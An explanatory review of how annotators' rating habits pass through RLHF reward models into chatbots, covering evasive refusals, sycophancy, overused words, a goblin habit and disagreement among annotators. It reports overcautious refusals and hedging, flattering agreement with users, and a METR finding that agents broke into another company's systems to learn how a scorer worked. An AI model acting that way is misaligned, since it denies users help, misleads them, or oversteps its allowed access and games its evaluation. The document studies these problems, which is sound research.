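Mu and colleagues describe answers that include the US suicide hotline number. For a user in the US, such an answer also includes a number they can call. An answer can have the first feature without the second only when the user writes from another country.

If every preference pair that differs in one of these features also differs in the other, the labels determine only the sum of their rewards. Suppose the sum is 0.405. The reward model could give all of it to the American number, all of it to a usable number, or half to each, and it would predict the annotators' choices equally well. Collecting more pairs from American users would not distinguish between these splits. But for a user in Nairobi, the first reward model favours a useless number and the second does not. The developers could get either one, depending on how the reward model generalises.

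The last step of training gives this ambiguity many chances to affect the model. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and then about 31,000 prompts with no human labels to train InstructGPT itself (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

OpenAI also had annotators who had supplied no training data compare the finished model's answers with those of the older GPT-3. They preferred the new model about as often as the original annotators did. This is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned the original annotators' personal quirks, but the comparison would not reveal a convention that both groups shared. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators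 and researchers.

### When a habit does not carry over

A rating habit can affect the reward only if some pairs contain answers that differ in the relevant feature. An annotator who prefers lists, for example, can't show that preference when both answers have one. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about agreement with users: a reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers can come only from pairs that contain one of each.

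In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how often models took a supportive, neutral or opposing stance on topics such as immigration. Training on example answers changed these stances quickly. In one small model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of that training. Subsequent preference training on widely used data usually changed stances much less, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. The researchers attribute the usually small effect to preferred and rejected answers that expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training could shift the model's stances.

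The starting model must also show the feature at least occasionally, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. So when Bhalla and colleagues taught a model odd traits, such as mentioning goblins, they first rewrote the example answers for 5% of prompts to show the trait. They then added preference pairs for 5% of prompts in which only the preferred answer showed it. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts. A habit can therefore take hold from a small part of the data if the pairs are consistent. The researchers could also suppress such traits by cancelling the unwanted feature during training.

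A strong penalty limits the damage. In the list example, training with β = 4 would raise the share of answers with lists from 10% to only 11%. But the penalty applies to everything the annotators rewarded, so a developer who sets it that high also gives up most of the improvements they wanted.

Finally, later training may undo the habit, although balanced data may not be enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. On reworded versions of the same questions, the models favoured the larger group by more than the mixture did. They also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions the training had not covered.

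The researchers then tried to remove the lean. A second round of training on example answers worked from every starting point, as long as the new mixture was close to even. DPO on an even mixture left the models roughly where they had been, and bringing a strongly partisan model back to the middle required a clear majority of the other side's answers. For some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, no mixture restored balance.

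The formula predicts the DPO result: an even split among annotators means a reward gap of zero, and exp(0) is 1, so the odds don't change. In the list example, if a company found its model using lists in 86.5% of answers, new annotators who were indifferent to lists would not fix the problem. At β = 0.1, getting back to 10% would take annotators who rejected lists 60% of the time.

The lean can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues used their models to train smaller ones, which picked up the lean even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who builds on someone else's model may therefore inherit a habit from annotators whose ratings they have never seen.

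### A tendency and a goal

The exponential formula describes only a tendency for some answers to become more likely and others less. A model with a goal also works towards an outcome and tries other means when its usual approach fails.

Suppose a chatbot that has learned to write lists is used in an app that can't display bullet points. If it has only a tendency to write lists, it may keep producing stray asterisks, or it may stop writing lists because its training included few in similar settings. If it has the goal of getting lists in front of users, it might number the items in words or suggest a different app. A model with the tendency and a model with the goal could still give identical answers to every training prompt. The formula applies equally to both because it describes how often a model gives an answer, not how the model arrives at it.

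Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of changing their models' answers, some without further training. With one method, called Override, models that had been politically neutral through both stages of training changed 58% of their answers. Models that began neutral and ended up leaning Republican changed 10%, and those that had leaned Republican from the first stage changed 2%. Training history evidently affects how firmly a lean is fixed. But these models were choosing options in a survey, and a fixed habit would explain the results as well as a goal would.

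The evidence is stronger for goal-like behaviour directed at scoring in general. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents that broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

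## Which rating habits have been traced into language models?

No one has published evidence that traces any of the best-known rating habits through every step, from annotators' choices to a reward model to a released chatbot. The closest case is Anthropic's evasive chatbot of 2022, mainly because the company could examine both the ratings and the model.

### Evasive refusals

Anthropic trained that chatbot on two sets of preference pairs, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose not to define either word and mostly let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked the chatbot for help with tasks such as editing a document, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the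 harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counted as the better one.

These instructions did not cover replies that were safe but useless. If one reply discusses a risky subject and the other declines to, the first will usually seem more harmful, so raters will favor the evasive one.

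The resulting chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful messages.

This explanation is somewhat credible because it comes from the company that collected the ratings. The researchers did not test it by having a second group rate the same replies under a different rule, but the indirect evidence is reasonably good. Reward models trained mainly on one set of ratings did much worse than chance at predicting the other, so they had clearly learned from the ratings to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

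Anthropic also later changed the rule, telling crowdworkers who compared the models in the second paper to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The researchers say this is why the chatbot trained on helpfulness and harmlessness ratings did not have a bigger lead in harmlessness over one trained on helpfulness ratings alone. The new rule changed a score, as in the ImageNet replication, without changing the chatbot itself.

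To get rid of the evasiveness, the team replaced the human harmlessness ratings with comparisons by a language model that followed a short list of written principles. The new chatbot explained its objections instead of dodging the subject. That fits the idea that the human ratings caused the evasiveness, but the team had also trained the new chatbot on answers that a model had criticised and rewritten, which could also have made it less evasive.

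A footnote in the first paper suggests another cause. In harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful reply, so these conversations got worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations got better. The researchers thought this useful for exploring bad behaviour but "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". If few pairs contained a reply that engaged carefully with a difficult request, annotators had little chance to reward one. Similarly, annotators for OpenAI's refusing chatbot rarely saw a needless refusal they could mark down.

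### Length and formatting

Annotators' taste alone may not explain why a chatbot writes long, heavily formatted answers. Long answers often contain more information, and headings can make them easier to use. An annotator who rewards thoroughness will make many of the same choices as one who rewards length.

Some research suggests that annotators respond to appearance. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite a study by Wu and Aji which found that human evaluators tend to put style above content. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that slight preferences for features such as bold type or emoji can change a model's behaviour substantially, as the exponential formula predicts.

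Bhalla and colleagues treat over-stylised answers as a well-known product of preference training, and propose several ways to stop a model from learning such features. In one of them, developers replace the reward *r* with

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*s*(*x*, *y*)

where *s* measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted feature and λ sets the size of the deduction. In the list example, deducting 0.405 from every answer with a list would cancel the reward for lists. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to a method that Park and colleagues devised in 2024 to stop answers from growing longer during training.

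Developers can make this correction without knowing why annotators preferred the feature, but it penalises a useful list as much as a decorative one. Even if it worked, developers would learn little about annotators, because the reward for length could come from a habit of picking the longer answer or from better answers happening to be longer. To distinguish the two, they would need pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths.

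### Sycophancy

Researchers have attributed sycophancy to annotators since at least 2023, when Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's preference data. According to a summary by Shapira and colleagues, they found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour sycophantic answers for different reasons. Some may prefer the answer that seems more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Others may share the user's mistake and pick the answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

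More recent measurements suggest that the lean towards agreement is real but small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. They applied it to three public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from members of the public who compare two chatbots; and Community Alignment, which has ratings from annotators in five countries. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the more agreeable answer won.

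| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators prefer agreement. But training can amplify a weak preference. By the formulas from the list example, a 59% win rate for agreeable answers would raise their share from 10% to roughly 80% at β = 0.1.

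Their better argument is that agreeing with the user is often right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable exceeded the share that were less agreeable by about 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So only the Chatbot Arena voters showed a strong preference for agreement with this kind of mistake. However, the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so voters may have preferred the more agreeable answer because its model was better in other ways.

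Even if the ratings are sound, a reward model could still learn to favor agreeing with users who are wrong. When users in the training data are mostly right, "agree with the user" predicts nearly the same choices as "agree with the user when they are right". Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise this possibility.

They think the datasets differ partly because each project asked people to do different things. A Chatbot Arena voter may choose whichever answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people rated replies to their own messages. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

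The evidence for the later steps comes from other systems. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often favour agreement with a false belief. They also report that a chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when the company rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it was unreliable. OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, according to an account cited by Shapira and colleagues. The episode is good evidence that a badly weighted reward can produce flattery, but weak evidence about annotation conventions, because such signals can come from ordinary users as well as hired annotators.

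Some sycophancy has nothing to do with ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that called for some pushback and found that placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no change to the models' training.

### Overused words

A popular theory attributes ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" to its annotators. In 2024 Alex Hern wrote in the Guardian that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. He argued that African workers had passed the word on to the model through the examples they supplied.

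ChatGPT's overuse of words such as "delve" is well documented. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of mostly biomedical papers and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words whose use had spiked for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human writers did.

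A 2025 study compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 by having each continue the first halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the Instruct version had also gone through instruction tuning, preference training and safety training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its text than in the human writing. The overuse therefore seems to arise after pretraining, but the comparison can't separate the effect of preference ratings from that of the other later stages.

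Evidence that annotators like these words is much weaker. In the first study, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without them. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they preferred the version without these words when "delve" was in the opening sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI.

The second study recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Participants compared abstracts containing many or few of the words favoured by the Instruct version, and chose the one with many 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person could supply 20. Their regression, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, gave the same 52.4% with a standard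 error of about 1.6 points, so the result could easily be chance. Juzek and Ward report the regression as significant because they tested whether the figure differed from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%.

Even if the preference is real, it is small. A win rate of 52.4% amounts to a reward gap of about 0.1, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured text by 2.6. By comparison, the use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, yet people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. The study also can't settle the argument about "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing one of the original 21 words.

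The claim about dialect has even less support. In their first paper, Juzek and Ward searched for the 21 words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. This test was weak because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" occurs once or twice per million words in ordinary news and Wikipedia text, so one article could change the result.

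Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a corpus of online news instead. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. This counts against Hern's version of the theory, although news is not business English. The corpus includes articles from after 2022, when the phrase became nearly three times as common, so AI-written text may have affected the ranking. The result also doesn't show whether annotators in India or Malaysia had an influence.

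Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations for why annotators might prefer the overused words. One is that annotators tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The other is that people who have to skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. That habit would be an annotation convention unrelated to dialect, and annotators anywhere might adopt it under time pressure.

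### OpenAI's goblins

Another verbal habit grew in ChatGPT's responses after OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses the company's training records to trace the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

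The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

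Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to the use of some of the model's outputs as example answers in further training, which made the model more likely to produce the same words. The example answers for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that the model also often mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

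OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention them.

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the clearest test. However, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately induced a goblin habit, which shows that training data can produce one. The same method induced cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict.

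The goblins are clearly a hidden objective in the weak sense, since OpenAI had rewarded them without knowing it. But the company does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human ratings, an AI judge or a written rubric, so we can't conclude from this case that annotators liked goblins.

### Did the habits come from pretraining?

A chatbot learns from ordinary text before annotators rate any of its answers, so a habit that looks like theirs may have come from that text rather than from their ratings. The same is true of a reward model, because developers usually build it from an existing language model.

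*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, the same group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama, versions of "Freedom".

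The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed from there, but 77,000 pairs did not close it, and largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

Annotators can't have caused a difference between models trained on the same ratings. An auditor who had only the Llama-based model might see its preference for freedom and wrongly infer that annotators had a rule about it. Still, the ratings moved both models closer together, so the annotators did have an influence. The experiment used small models and one-word answers, and it did not test habits such as length or evasiveness.

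The evidence for an early origin is more direct for sycophancy. Huang and Cai tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models from different points in training in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026). In each trial, they presented a short moral story, such as one about someone who baked cookies with peanuts for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, then added a user message that either disagreed or said something neutral. They measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral message.

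Most of the models already gave way to users before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In OLMo-3 7B, measured sycophancy rose from 24 to 59 percentage points when the developers added instruction-style data towards the end of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until training on example answers, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 models, post-training typically raised or lowered it by about 11 points. These results fit poorly with the idea that annotators' ratings are the main source of sycophancy. But the rise in OLMo-3 suggests that ordinary web text was not the source either, and instruction-style data may carry habits from the people or chatbots that wrote it.

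Post-training had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in finished models from earlier versions, after allowing for how each behaved without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from the version saved after its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with only 19% for a different model built from the same base. Two chatbots with the same average score can therefore give way on quite different questions, depending on how their developers trained them. The study does not show whether annotators' conventions, example answers or something else in that training caused these differences.

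Huang and Cai's measure also differs from sycophancy in the usual sense. They inserted both possible verdicts for every story, so a model that changed its answer was sometimes correcting a bad one.

Pretraining is a less convincing explanation for verbal habits. Llama's base version rarely used "nuanced", and OpenAI's models mentioned goblins mostly when using one personality. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a Mandarin construction similar to "not X but Y" and found 2.38 to 8.68 uses per 10,000 characters in commercial models, against 0.942 in human writing. Twelve versions of open models, some from before post-training and some from after, had rates between 0 and 1.41. If ordinary pretraining produced the habit, the open models should have shown it too. It is not known what the commercial developers did differently, and they may have used AI-written examples as well as human ratings.

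### Ranking the cases

The evidence that a habit came from annotators is strongest for evasive refusals. Anthropic had access to the ratings when it attributed the refusals to them, and the instructions left room for annotators to favour evasive replies. The evidence is next strongest for sycophancy. Researchers have measured ratings that favour agreement, a reward for agreement and a change in model behaviour, but in different systems. Many models also give way to users before anyone has rated their answers.

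Overused words come third. They seem to become more common after pretraining, but the best evidence that annotators favour them may be a chance result. Length and formatting come last, because it is hard to tell whether annotators reward long answers out of habit or because they rightly judge them to be better.

The goblin case would rank first among links between a reward and a model's behaviour. This ranking covers only links between human ratings and behaviour, so it excludes the case unless OpenAI reveals that human ratings produced the reward.

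A much stronger test would repeat the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues with reward models and chatbots instead of simple classifiers, starting from the same base model each time.

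## What happens when annotators follow different rules?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, even when its training labels come from annotators who followed different rules. The score then blends those rules, and the highest-scoring answer can be one that most annotators ranked second. The harm depends partly on whether annotators disagree because they follow different rules or because individual annotators are inconsistent.

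### How often annotators disagree

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, the annotators who supplied its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Screening doesn't explain this agreement. OpenAI had chosen these annotators partly because their rankings matched the researchers' own in a screening test, but a second group who took no such test agreed 77.3% of the time.

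An average like this can describe very different situations. Ignoring ties, 72.6% could mean that in every comparison about 84% of annotators favour the same answer, or that annotators are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

OpenAI also gave its annotators different priorities at different stages. When they labelled training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that training for harmlessness would have required difficult decisions, which they left for later. An annotator labelling training data and one doing the final evaluation could therefore follow their instructions and still give opposite labels to the same pair of answers. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the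 model's greatest limitation was that it usually obeyed users even when this could cause harm. The training priority may have contributed to this, but they did not test that by training a second model under the other priority.

The evaluation instructions also left a lot to annotators' judgment. Annotators could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was "much more helpful" and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine. Two careful people could easily disagree about what counts as "much more helpful". In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". OpenAI revised its instructions during the project and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, where unwritten conventions can form.

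Even a rule that everyone follows can have side effects. OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and its researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, its response to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

More recent studies report frequent disagreement too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators preferred different answers in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Neither figure counts pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali,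 Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. In 85.3% of cases, people who rated the same answer for the same quality gave different ratings.

These figures don't show that agreement has fallen since 2022. Ali and colleagues count a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement, and adding annotators makes it less likely that they all agree. If 84% of annotators favour the same answer in every comparison, two annotators will agree 73% of the time, but four will all agree only about half the time.

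### How a reward model blends two rules

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the rule the annotator was following. They prove that Bradley–Terry training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the sum of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other answers. The reward model ranks answers by Borda score.

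Suppose a user asks a risky question and there are three possible answers. A is detailed and includes dangerous information, B is useful but leaves out the dangerous parts, and C is a flat refusal. Sixty percent of the annotators follow the rule "most helpful first" and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% follow the rule "safe answers first, then the most helpful" and rank them B, C, A. The annotators compare each pair of answers equally often.

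| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority of annotators prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest Borda score, so the reward model ranks B first.

This happens because the reward model has only one score per answer to fit all the comparisons. At the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total wins in the data. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so answers with more wins get higher scores. In this example, B scores about 0.31 above A, and C about 1.24 below A. The reward model then predicts that A will beat B 42% of the time, although A wins 60% of those comparisons in the data. By the exponential formula for RLHF, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of B relative to A by about 21.

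Including the refusal, C, changes the outcome even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40% and the reward model would score A higher. With C in the data, B scores higher because every annotator prefers B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. A would come out ahead again if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C. So a developer who decides which answers to show, and how often, may also be deciding which annotators' rule prevails.

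B may well be the best choice here, since everyone finds it at least tolerable. The Borda count often favours such compromises, but it can't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where A is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everyone. On average A is worth 6 and B only 2.8, yet the reward model still ranks B first. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average values, since an even split between two answers looks the same whichever side cares more.

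The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the example with the risky question, the 60% could falsely claim to prefer the refusal, C, to B. The scores would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A, the majority's preferred answer, would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT partly meets these assumptions, because annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt and the reward model learned from every pair among them. But usually only one annotator compared each pair. The reward model would therefore blend conflicting rules across similar prompts, and the blend would also depend on how it generalises from one prompt to another.

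### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. A large spread pulls the probability towards one half.

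This model can fit the example with the risky question almost perfectly. It gives A the highest average and a very wide spread, and B and C narrow spreads, with B clearly ahead of C. A developer can then see that A is controversial and decide what to do. Ranking answers by their average would favour A, while ranking them by a cautious low estimate would favour B.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include whether an annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so that standard is hidden context. But the prompts revealed the standard, because most of the dangerous requests were in the harmlessness set. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. Its labels matched human ones 63% of the time when both used the same standard, about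 as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers.

They then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The "low estimate" is the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below.

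| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by low estimate | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
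| Ten score levels, ranked by low estimate | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low estimate of their score, which penalises any answer that divides annotators. Learning a range of scores did not help by itself. When the researchers ranked answers by average score, the new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

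The method also gives a rough measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains. In the version that estimates an average score and a spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop shows that the method can detect a conflict between two rules, at least when researchers have deliberately mixed data from each in equal parts.

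The average-and-spread method of Siththaranjan and colleagues did less well on disagreements that arose naturally. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs of answers that had strongly divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Standard reward models scored slightly below that. The average-and-spread method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it was much worse than the standard models at predicting which answer annotators preferred. A revised version that also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference scored 0.62 and 0.58, with no loss of accuracy. A third design, which predicts how annotators' ratings will spread over a five-point scale, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better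 than guessing, but too low for a developer to rely on the model to find every contested answer.

A wide spread doesn't show what caused it either. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random wavering and differences between people as hidden context, so their method can flag an answer as contested without showing that annotators followed different rules.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs that annotators disagreed on and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table lists the most common ones. The percentages overlap because a pair can have several causes.

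| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20% of the pairs that divided annotators contained two refusals that handled the request differently. For example, one might correct a prejudiced assumption in the question while the other discussed it more gently.

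Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes, but their evidence is incomplete. They inferred the causes from the answers, and when three of them sorted the same examples, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). More importantly, they did not check whether an annotator who chose the shorter answer once would do so again. Someone with no firm view on length might choose the longer answer one day and the shorter one the next, and the resulting disagreement with another annotator would look the same as one caused by taste.

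Ratings may favour longer answers overall, but individual annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be. A reward for length could therefore arise simply because more annotators want detail than brevity.

The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on each annotator's label separately. Dataset publishers can make the problem worse by removing evidence of disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement, and only combined labels were public for both datasets until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones.

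### Whose ratings count

Developers have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings from their study in five ways and used the results to train seven small and medium-sized language models with DPO. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of each model's answers.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
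| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, but their results would look much the same if the disagreement were noise. The methods they compared left different amounts of training data. People disagreed about roughly 85% of items, so keeping only the unanimous ones discarded most of the dataset. Averaging, the usual remedy for random error, did nearly as well as keeping everything. The results are still a good reason not to discard contested items.

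The question format mattered too. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than average ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'.

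This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model, since everyone rated answers from the same pool. But the effects are much smaller than those of combining ratings differently. People within a group also disagreed a great deal, so "women's ratings" do not reflect a single rule. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, so a higher score for emotional awareness means only that GPT-4o-mini rated the answers as more emotionally aware.

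### Annotators who disagree with themselves

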